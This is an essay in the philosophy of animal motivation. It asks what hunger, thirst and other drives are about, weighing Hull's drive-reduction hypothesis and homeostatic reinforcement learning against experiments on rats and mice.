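The simplest sceptical view, that drives strengthen responses an animal already has, doesn't fit the rats that approached the salt lever, since they had learned to retreat from it. A general urge to nibble levers, released by their appetite, wouldn't explain this either, because the lever that signalled nothing should then have attracted them too. But I don't think any of these experiments rules out a better version of the view, in which the rats' expectation represents salt and their appetite only changes how they respond to that expectation.

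But the sceptic can't explain all lever pressing as a response that a drive switches on. When the rats tasted sucrose again after becoming ill, there was no lever or chain in the cage, so nothing weakened the action itself. Yet afterwards they performed the first action less often. The natural explanation is that they knew the action led to sucrose and no longer wanted sucrose. So rats represent the outcomes of some of their actions, even if their drives don't.

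On the outcome view, a need should direct an animal towards whatever it expects to meet that need. The salt lever and the food tray fit this well, but the food lever is harder to explain. If hunger is for food and a rat's disposition to press represents that pressing brings food, a hungry rat should press straight away. But a rat that learned to press while full doesn't press straight away when hungry. Papineau can explain this by saying that the rat never acquired a disposition to press when hungry, just as the primate never acquired a disposition to shake trees when it saw a predator.

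The rat that learned to press while hungry and keeps pressing when full is a harder case for Papineau, because the drive that should trigger its disposition is gone. He could say that the rat has acquired a separate desire for that food, much as an animal can come to want to pass a landmark on the way to food. This desire would guide the rat even without hunger, until the rat eats the food while full and finds that it isn't very good. This is plausible, but it means that hunger often influences pressing only through a desire it helped to create.

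The behaviour view fits the finding that hunger most directly affects the steps closest to eating, since a drive to eat would be expected to control approaching and opening the tray more closely than the earlier steps. Sniffing and nibbling a metal lever also look like attempts to eat. But defenders of this view can't explain why the salt-deprived rats nibbled one lever and not another without referring to salt.

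Incentive learning fits the reinforcement view, because a rat learns what food is worth by finding out how rewarding it is in a particular state. The salt experiment is compatible with this view if a drive is for whatever *would* reinforce behaviour. The rats' reactions suggest that the salt solution would have been rewarding when they first approached the lever, although it hadn't yet rewarded anything they did. The experiment does rule out the idea that a drive does no more than determine how rewarding something is once the animal has it, because the rats' salt appetite attracted them to the lever before they had any salt to enjoy. Whether relief from a drive is itself rewarding is a further question, which recordings from hunger neurons help to answer.

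### Is hunger a desire?

Butlin's argument in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* rests partly on incentive learning. According to Matthen, Butlin relies on Dickinson and Dawson (1988) and argues that hunger affects action less directly than a desire does, by changing what an animal finds rewarding. Butlin thinks his account has an advantage over Schroeder's reward theory because it distinguishes sharply between drives and desires.

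Byrnes describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. A second group, which had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty, strongly favoured the lever. If thirst were a desire for something to drink, it is hard to see why rats that knew the lever produced a drink would need this experience.

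Perhaps the rats didn't know that sugar water could satisfy their thirst. A hungry person may walk past an unfamiliar fruit because they don't realise it is edible, but this wouldn't show that their hunger wasn't a desire for food. When Shipley and Colwill used weaker sugar water, thirsty rats adjusted without special experience. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty.

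This reply to Butlin is less convincing for hunger. Balleine's hungry rats entered the tray readily, so they already responded to the food as something that suited their hunger. A defender of the reply would have to say that whatever controlled their lever pressing couldn't use this information. But then hunger guides some actions immediately and others only after learning, which is close to what Butlin says.

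Matthen still counts hunger as a desire and thinks the disagreement is about what makes a desire derived. He holds that one desire can derive from another only by reasoning, and he takes Butlin and Schroeder to count any application of a general disposition to particular conditions as derivation. Approaching the tray may be enough to meet Matthen's definition of a desire to eat, since it doesn't require a desire to prompt every useful action. But if a state counts as a desire only when it combines freely with what the animal knows about its actions, Butlin is right about the rats' hunger.

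### Carruthers on pleasure as a carrier of value

Peter Carruthers offers a different way to understand what changes in these rats. In a 2025 post on The Brains Blog about the book *Explaining our Actions*, he argues that pleasure represents value to the animal's survival and reproduction, while displeasure represents the opposite. An animal needs no concept of this value for its pleasure to carry information about it, and that information explains why pleasure is useful in making decisions. Carruthers thinks pleasure can even be unconscious, as when the gut sends the brain signals about sugar and fat.

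Carruthers holds that to desire something is to represent it in a way that includes some pleasure. Someone deciding whether to go for a swim imagines swimming, feels pleasure or displeasure at the thought, and so comes to represent the swim, correctly or not, as good or bad.

In *On Valence*, Carruthers holds that pleasure and displeasure represent value. He rejects the theory that pleasure is a command, roughly "more of this!", and displeasure a command for less. If he is right, a full rat that keeps working for pellets has an out-of-date estimate of their value, which it corrects by eating some. Similarly, a rat that enjoys a sweet pellet without calories represents it as more valuable than it is.

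If hunger only represented food as valuable, a starving rat's hunger in an empty cage would be correct and in no way unfulfilled, which would be odd. Carruthers avoids this result by allowing that desires also include an automatic urge to act, whose purpose is to change the world. The urge affects decisions only indirectly, through the unpleasant effort that resisting it can take. Hunger might therefore have two kinds of content, one that can be correct or incorrect and another that can be fulfilled or unfulfilled.

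### Content without a desire for the outcome

A state can have content without being a desire that an animal uses to work out what to do. On a teleosemantic theory, hunger can be for food because it exists to get food, however it does so. Hunger attracts a rat to the tray, makes it readier to eat, and makes the pellets it eats more rewarding, so that it works for them later. These effects differ greatly, but they all help to get food into the rat. The smoke alarm's dial, by contrast, only changes the alarm's sensitivity.

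The sceptic can reply that this explains why hunger evolved, not what the rat represents. On this view, the rat represents food when it expects food at the tray or wants pellets enough to press for them, and hunger only influences those states. The disagreement is partly about what a state must do to count as a representation. Anyone who thinks it must take part in reasoning has good grounds for excluding hunger. But hunger qualifies if a state only needs to have the function of bringing about an outcome and to work together with information about how to do so.

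Dickinson and Nicholas's rats are hard to reconcile with the more generous standard, because their salt appetite made them press even if pressing had never brought them salt. But a drive can have the function of getting salt even if it doesn't always direct an animal to the best action. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of Kenyan elephants that had chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain. For a wild animal, becoming active around things it has encountered along with salt may often be a good way to find more.

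The experiments do not show exactly what such a drive is for. The liquid in Robinson and Berridge's experiment supplied both a salty taste and sodium, so the rats' appetite could have been for either. But the experiments do give some reason to distinguish the content of a drive from the content of the desires it helps to create, because Balleine's full rats kept pressing for a food when they had no hunger for it, and his hungry rats hardly pressed for a food that they were ready to collect from the tray.

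## Whether relieving a drive is what reinforces behaviour

An ordinary meal makes a rat less hungry, meets its need for energy, and makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to the meal. If these effects always had the same cause, whatever reinforced a hungry rat's behaviour would also be what its body needed and what ended its hunger. Hunger would then have the same object on the outcome view, the reinforcement view, and the older view that a desire is for whatever ends it. The three views differ only when something has some of these effects without the others.

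Clark Hull's drive-reduction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that the outcome a drive is designed to secure will coincide with the effect that reinforces behaviour. Hull held that an event reinforces behaviour by reducing a drive. When a pellet makes a hungry rat less hungry, this reduction strengthens the link between seeing the lever and pressing it. A full rat should therefore learn very little from being given food, since it has no hunger to reduce. Hull first tied reinforcement to a fall in the animal's need, and later to a fall in the stimulation that the need produces. The change matters if an animal can become less hungry without being any better fed.

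Olds (1958) describes this theory's rather bleak picture of motivation, in which drive and punishment are the same thing, a massive stimulation from harmful conditions such as a lack of food, and a reward is just the stimulation dying down. Olds thought that his own experiments greatly weakened the theory. His rats pressed a lever that sent a small electric current into their brains, although the current supplied nothing their bodies lacked. A supporter of Hull could reply that the current might switch off a drive directly, but that reply is harder to make when the reward is a drink or a mate.

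### Sweetness without calories

In 1950, Sheffield and Roby trained hungry rats to run a maze for saccharin, which is sweet but can't meet a need for energy because it passes through the body chemically unchanged. They concluded that the taste is rewarding in its own right. A supporter of Hull could reply that sweetness had become rewarding through the rats' earlier meals, when sweet food had reduced their hunger. But if that were the only reason, the rats should have lost interest in saccharin, as a dog eventually ignores a bell that no longer comes before food, and they kept working for it.

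The result supports the reinforcement view's implication that the sweet pellet without calories can give a hungry rat what its hunger is for. This is also compatible with the behaviour view, and defenders of the outcome view can still say that the sweetness fooled the rats. Hull's supporters can reply that a sweet taste briefly reduces hunger without reducing the need for food. That would save the hypothesis, but relief would then no longer be a reliable guide to what the body lacks.

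Saccharin is also a weaker reward than sugar. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, separated the effects of taste and nutrition. Taste alone made animals prefer something and consume more of it, but it reinforced their behaviour much less. Animals responded more and more over time for sucrose, but not for taste without nutrition. We would expect this on the outcome view, since a learning process that exists to get animals fed should be sensitive to whether they were fed. A defender of the reinforcement view can accept that taste and nutrition both reinforce, but must then decide whether a rat given saccharin has got all of what its hunger is for or only part of it.

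### Copulation without ejaculation

In 1951, Sheffield, Wulff and Backer let male rats run to a female in heat and start copulating, but separated each pair before the male ejaculated. If ejaculation is what reduces the male's sexual drive, these encounters should have left the males at least as aroused as before. Under Hull's hypothesis, nothing should then have reinforced their running, but they learned to run to the female faster.

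Later experiments often use conditioned place preference, in which experimenters give an animal an experience in one compartment and then see whether it chooses to spend time there. According to *Modeling Human Sexual Motivation in Rodents*, several intromissions without ejaculation are enough to make a male prefer the compartment, though ejaculation seems to work better. Mounting without intromission is not enough. Females come to prefer a place where they have received several intromissions, and even artificial stimulation of the cervix has this effect.

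These results count against Hull more than against any of the three views of content. On the reinforcement view, the drive is for intromission, or for the sensations it produces. On the behaviour view, the drive can be for copulation, though it also prompts mounting, and mounting alone didn't reinforce. The results pose little difficulty for the outcome view if it is combined with Neander's malfunction test, which already implies that the desire is for sexual activity and not for conception. Supporters of Hull can point out that ejaculation was the stronger reward, so relief may add to reinforcement even if it isn't necessary for it.

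The evidence about mounting is mixed. In 1961, Whalen gave male rats a choice in a T-maze between an intact female and one with a closed vagina, and they showed no clear preference for the intact one. Mounting may have some value for them, or choosing a partner and choosing a place may depend on different things.

### Milk in the mouth and milk in the stomach

In 1952, Miller and Kessen fitted hungry rats with tubes into their stomachs and trained them in a T-maze. The rats received milk directly into their stomachs if they turned one way and salt water if they turned the other. They learned to turn the way that brought milk. Other rats that drank their milk normally learned faster.

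An earlier experiment by Kohn suggested an explanation for the difference other than taste. Kohn gave hungry rats 14 cubic centimetres of enriched milk by mouth, the same amount of milk through a tube, or the same amount of salt water through a tube, then measured how fast they worked for food. Milk through the tube reduced their hunger, and milk by mouth reduced it more. A follow-up experiment measured how much milk the rats drank in the next ten minutes and found the same pattern. Miller could therefore say that milk by mouth was the stronger reward because it relieved more hunger, as Hull's hypothesis predicts.

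Other studies gave the hypothesis less support. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that in some, rats wouldn't press a bar at all to feed themselves through a stomach tube, and in others they earned only about 30% of the calories they would normally eat. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where they expected milk in the stomach, but ran to a place where they could drink it. In one experiment, rats wouldn't press for either stomach feeding or a mouthful of saccharin alone, but they learned to press for the two together.

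Food in the stomach can also change what a rat likes. In an experiment from 1968, Garvin Holman let hungry rats drink flavoured saccharin for five minutes, then immediately infused nutritious food into their stomachs (Sclafani, 2016, *Ingestive Classics*). The rats came to prefer that flavour, although it had no calories. So food in the stomach may reinforce a preference for a flavour more readily than it reinforces pressing a bar.

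*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) discusses an experiment on thirst that separates relief from reinforcement more clearly. Thirsty birds first learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key supplied water instead. Birds that received this water by mouth soon switched to the yellow key, then pecked less as their thirst declined. Birds that received the same amount directly into the stomach never switched. Yet when birds got water by both routes, they stopped pecking once the total reached a certain amount, however it was divided between mouth and stomach. Water in the stomach therefore relieved their thirst without reinforcing the pecking that delivered it.

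Miller and Kessen's rats support the outcome view, since food reached their bodies and they learned without eating anything. The behaviour view can answer that a reward needn't be what a drive is for, and that the effect was weak. The birds are a better case for the behaviour view, because drinking reinforced their behaviour. The reinforcement view has a problem because reinforcement comes in degrees and fulfilment seemingly doesn't. If stomach feeding reinforces one action weakly and another not at all, the view needs a way to decide how much reinforcement is enough to fulfil the drive.

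### Switching hunger on and off

Experimenters can now control some of the cells that produce a drive. AgRP neurons, named after a protein they release, are in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. They become active when an animal is short of energy, and switching them on makes a full mouse eat voraciously.

In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), Betley and colleagues tested whether activity in AgRP neurons is unpleasant. Mice avoided having these neurons activated and learned to prefer flavours and places paired with silencing them. Silencing the neurons gave the mice no nourishment, so the relief itself seems to have reinforced these preferences. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* likewise links briefly silencing these neurons to learning about a particular setting.

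Thirst looks similar. Betley and colleagues found that mice also learned to avoid activation of thirst neurons. William Allen, Liqun Luo and colleagues at Stanford found that mice would press a lever to pause artificial stimulation of such neurons. Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* presents the Stanford study as support for drive reduction, at least for thirst.

This is the best evidence for Hull's hypothesis, but it is awkward for anyone who uses the hypothesis to say what drives are about. The pause ended the mouse's artificial thirst and reinforced its pressing, so by Whyte's definition the thirst was for the pause. It is more natural to say that the thirst was for water and that the experimenters had found a way to turn it off. The outcome view implies this, because thirst exists to get animals water. A defender of the reinforcement view could exclude interference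 with the brain, but would need a reason that doesn't depend on what thirst evolved to secure.

### Hunger neurons at the sight of food

If eating reinforces behaviour by quietening hunger neurons, the neurons should become quiet as the animal eats. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded these neurons in awake mice and found that they become quiet mostly before eating begins. The neurons carried a protein that glows more brightly when they are active. When mice that had fasted overnight received a pellet of chow, the glow dropped by 37% within five minutes, most of it in well under a minute. On average, 96% of the drop came before the first bite.

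A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect. Peanut butter reduced the neurons' activity more than chow did, and unlike chow, it reduced activity even in mice that had not fasted. Caged peanut butter that the mice could see and smell but not eat also reduced activity. When the experimenters took food away, activity rose again, though far more slowly than it had fallen. The rise was smaller if the mice had had half an hour to eat.

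Taken literally, the idea that a drive is for whatever makes it go away would now imply that hunger is for finding food. But a mouse that has found a pellet goes on to eat it, which would be hard to understand if finding the pellet had already fulfilled its hunger.

Someone who thinks relieving a drive reinforces behaviour could deny that the hunger had gone, since a mouse in front of a pellet is as ready to eat as before. Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019), in *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, suggest that this is possible because NPY, a chemical signal from AgRP neurons, keeps working after the neurons stop firing. On this account, the sight of food quietens one source of hunger, and eating ends the hunger itself. But if hunger can continue without the firing, then experiments in which silencing the neurons taught mice something don't show that ending hunger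 would have taught them the same thing.

Another way to save the idea is to count only lasting relief. Later recordings showed that the neurons soon become active again unless the mouse eats, and that nutrients infused into the stomach reduce their activity for longer, with a larger reduction when the infusion contains more calories. Hunger would then be for nutrients in the gut, which is close to the outcome view. But hunger also returns a few hours after a good meal, so the idea needs a standard for how long relief must last. The obvious standard is how long the body can go without food, but this appeals to the body's need for food, which the idea was supposed to do without.

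A related difficulty for the reinforcement view is that if mice learn to prefer what quiets these neurons, they should learn to go where they can see food, even when they can't eat it. A defender can say that the sight of food is rewarding because it predicts eating, just as a light excited monkeys' dopamine neurons once the monkeys had learned that it predicted juice. If so, the effect of seeing food should fade when eating doesn't follow. The smell of peanut butter hidden under the cage did have a small effect that disappeared within eight minutes. But the neurons also responded the first time the mice encountered chocolate, so the response can't depend entirely on having eaten that particular food before.

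Chen and colleagues suggest that the early drop stops a mouse from searching once it has found food. This would make sense if AgRP neurons mainly drive searching. A defender of the behaviour view could then treat hunger as more than one command, with "find food" ending when food appears and "eat" continuing until the animal is full. More recently, *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* describes a smell pathway that produces satiety before a meal, so even the "eat" command may begin to weaken before the animal swallows anything.

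### Hunger as something that makes food better

Hunger neurons might promote eating by making food more rewarding, rather than by causing an unpleasant feeling that lasts until the animal eats. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, experimenters stimulated AgRP neurons in mice and stopped before any food was available. The mice came to prefer the food they got afterwards, and after a single trial they would overeat it.

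The timing is a problem for Hull because the firing had already stopped when the food arrived, so the food could not have reinforced anything by stopping it. A supporter could reply that the food relieved hunger the firing had left behind. In that case, the preference for food that followed the stimulation shows that something other than quietening the neurons can reinforce behaviour.

The disagreement with Betley and colleagues may be smaller than it looks. The review *Obesity* calls it controversial whether the neurons work through reward or through relief from discomfort, and describes the two sides as studying different situations. Activity in these neurons could be unpleasant when food is absent and still make food more rewarding when it is present.

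Recent work has traced part of the second effect. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* reports that activity in AgRP neurons increases the dopamine released in response to food. This activity doesn't raise dopamine on its own, and it doesn't change the response to a non-food object or a rewarding drug. The neurons apparently reduce inhibition of dopamine cells, so food excites those cells more. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* also links AgRP neurons to eating more of especially rewarding foods when energy is short.

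These results fit the version of the reinforcement view on which hunger is for whatever reinforces behaviour *because* the animal is hungry. A drug may reinforce a hungry mouse's behaviour, but on this version, if hunger adds nothing to the drug's effect, the hunger isn't for the drug. The outcome view can explain the same selectivity by saying that hunger evolved to get animals food and so makes only food more attractive. The dopamine results don't settle which part of a meal hunger makes more rewarding, the taste or what comes after it.

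### Reward as movement towards a set point

Keramati and Gutkin turned Hull's idea into a mathematical theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning. The body regulates quantities such as glucose and temperature, each of which has an ideal value or set point. Drive is the distance of the body's present state from its set points. If *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the gaps between each quantity and its set point, then

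*D* = (|*d*₁|ⁿ + |*d*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

The numbers *n* and *m* determine how quickly drive grows as the gaps widen. Keramati and Gutkin assume *n* > *m* > 1. The reward from an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose that *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, and that energy is the only quantity out of balance. Drive is then the square of the energy deficit. Three identical meals, each worth 10 units of energy, have very different rewards for a rat that starts 20 units short:

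| Meal | Deficit before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, then 10 | 400, then 100 | 300 |
| Second | 10, then 0 | 100, then 0 | 100 |
| Third | 0, then 10 units too much | 0, then 100 | −100 |

So food is more rewarding to a hungrier rat, and too much of it is punishing. One need can also reduce the reward from meeting another. If the rat is 10 units short of energy and 20 units short of water, its drive is the square root of 10⁴ + 20⁴, or about 412. A meal that removes the energy deficit lowers the drive to 400, so the reward is about 12, when it would be 100 if the rat were not short of water.

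Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which seeks as much of this reward as possible will also keep its body as close as possible to the set points, provided that it discounts later rewards. Let each reward count for γ times as much for every step the animal has to wait, where γ is less than 1. If *D*₀ is the drive at the start and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the total reward works out as

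*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The starting drive is fixed, so a rat can increase the total only by reducing the drives that follow. With γ at 0.9, a rat that eats the first two meals straight away earns 300 + 90 = 390, while one that waits a step first earns 270 + 81 = 351. Without discounting, both would earn 400, so even a very hungry rat would gain nothing by starting sooner.

The theory also answers some old objections to Hull. Money and warning lights don't reduce any drive, but an animal can learn that they lead to things that do. Another objection is that animals act before they are in need. In one experiment, animals received a cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without the ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned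 to warm up in advance. According to the theory, this response is worth learning because it reduces the total deviation, even though it first pushes the temperature away from its set point.

Matthen doubted that a return to balance could reward a hungry animal, since blood sugar recovers only after a delay. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the brain estimates the effect of food from its taste and smell, and calculates the reward from that estimate. This would explain why the birds learned nothing from water in the stomach, since they had no taste from which to estimate its effect. It explains Miller and Kessen's results with rats less well, unless receptors in the gut can also contribute to the estimate. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt appetite, where dopamine responses depend on both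 the taste and the animal's state.

If every estimate were accurate, reinforcement would lead animals to what their bodies need, and the reinforcement and outcome views would rarely differ. With saccharin, the estimate is wrong. For a rat that is 20 units short, a drink that tastes like a 10-unit meal gives a reward of 300, but the rat is still 20 units short afterwards, so the next drink gives 300 as well. This would continue until the rat learned that the taste was misleading, which may partly explain why taste without nutrition was such a weak reinforcer in Beeler and colleagues' experiments.

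Keramati and Gutkin suggest that saccharin attracts a rat because the rat overestimates how far it will reduce the drive. That sounds like the outcome view, on which the rat is mistaken about the saccharin. But to explain overeating, they also consider an extra reward, *T*, that very tasty food provides whether or not the animal is hungry. If *T* were 150, the reward for the third meal in the table would be 50 instead of −100, and the rat would keep eating. Saccharin might be rewarding for this reason instead, and then the rat could want a sweet taste for its own sake without being mistaken.

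Testing full rats would help to separate these explanations. A full rat has no deficit that sweetness could seem to reduce, so an overestimate alone wouldn't make saccharin rewarding to it, but *T* would. Animals eat palatable food when they aren't hungry, which suggests that something like *T* exists. But a reward that is the same with or without hunger is poor evidence of what hunger is for, so the reinforcement view should count only the reward that hunger adds. In this theory, the reward that hunger adds to saccharin comes entirely from the mistaken estimate, so even defenders of the reinforcement view have some reason to say that the rat was fooled.
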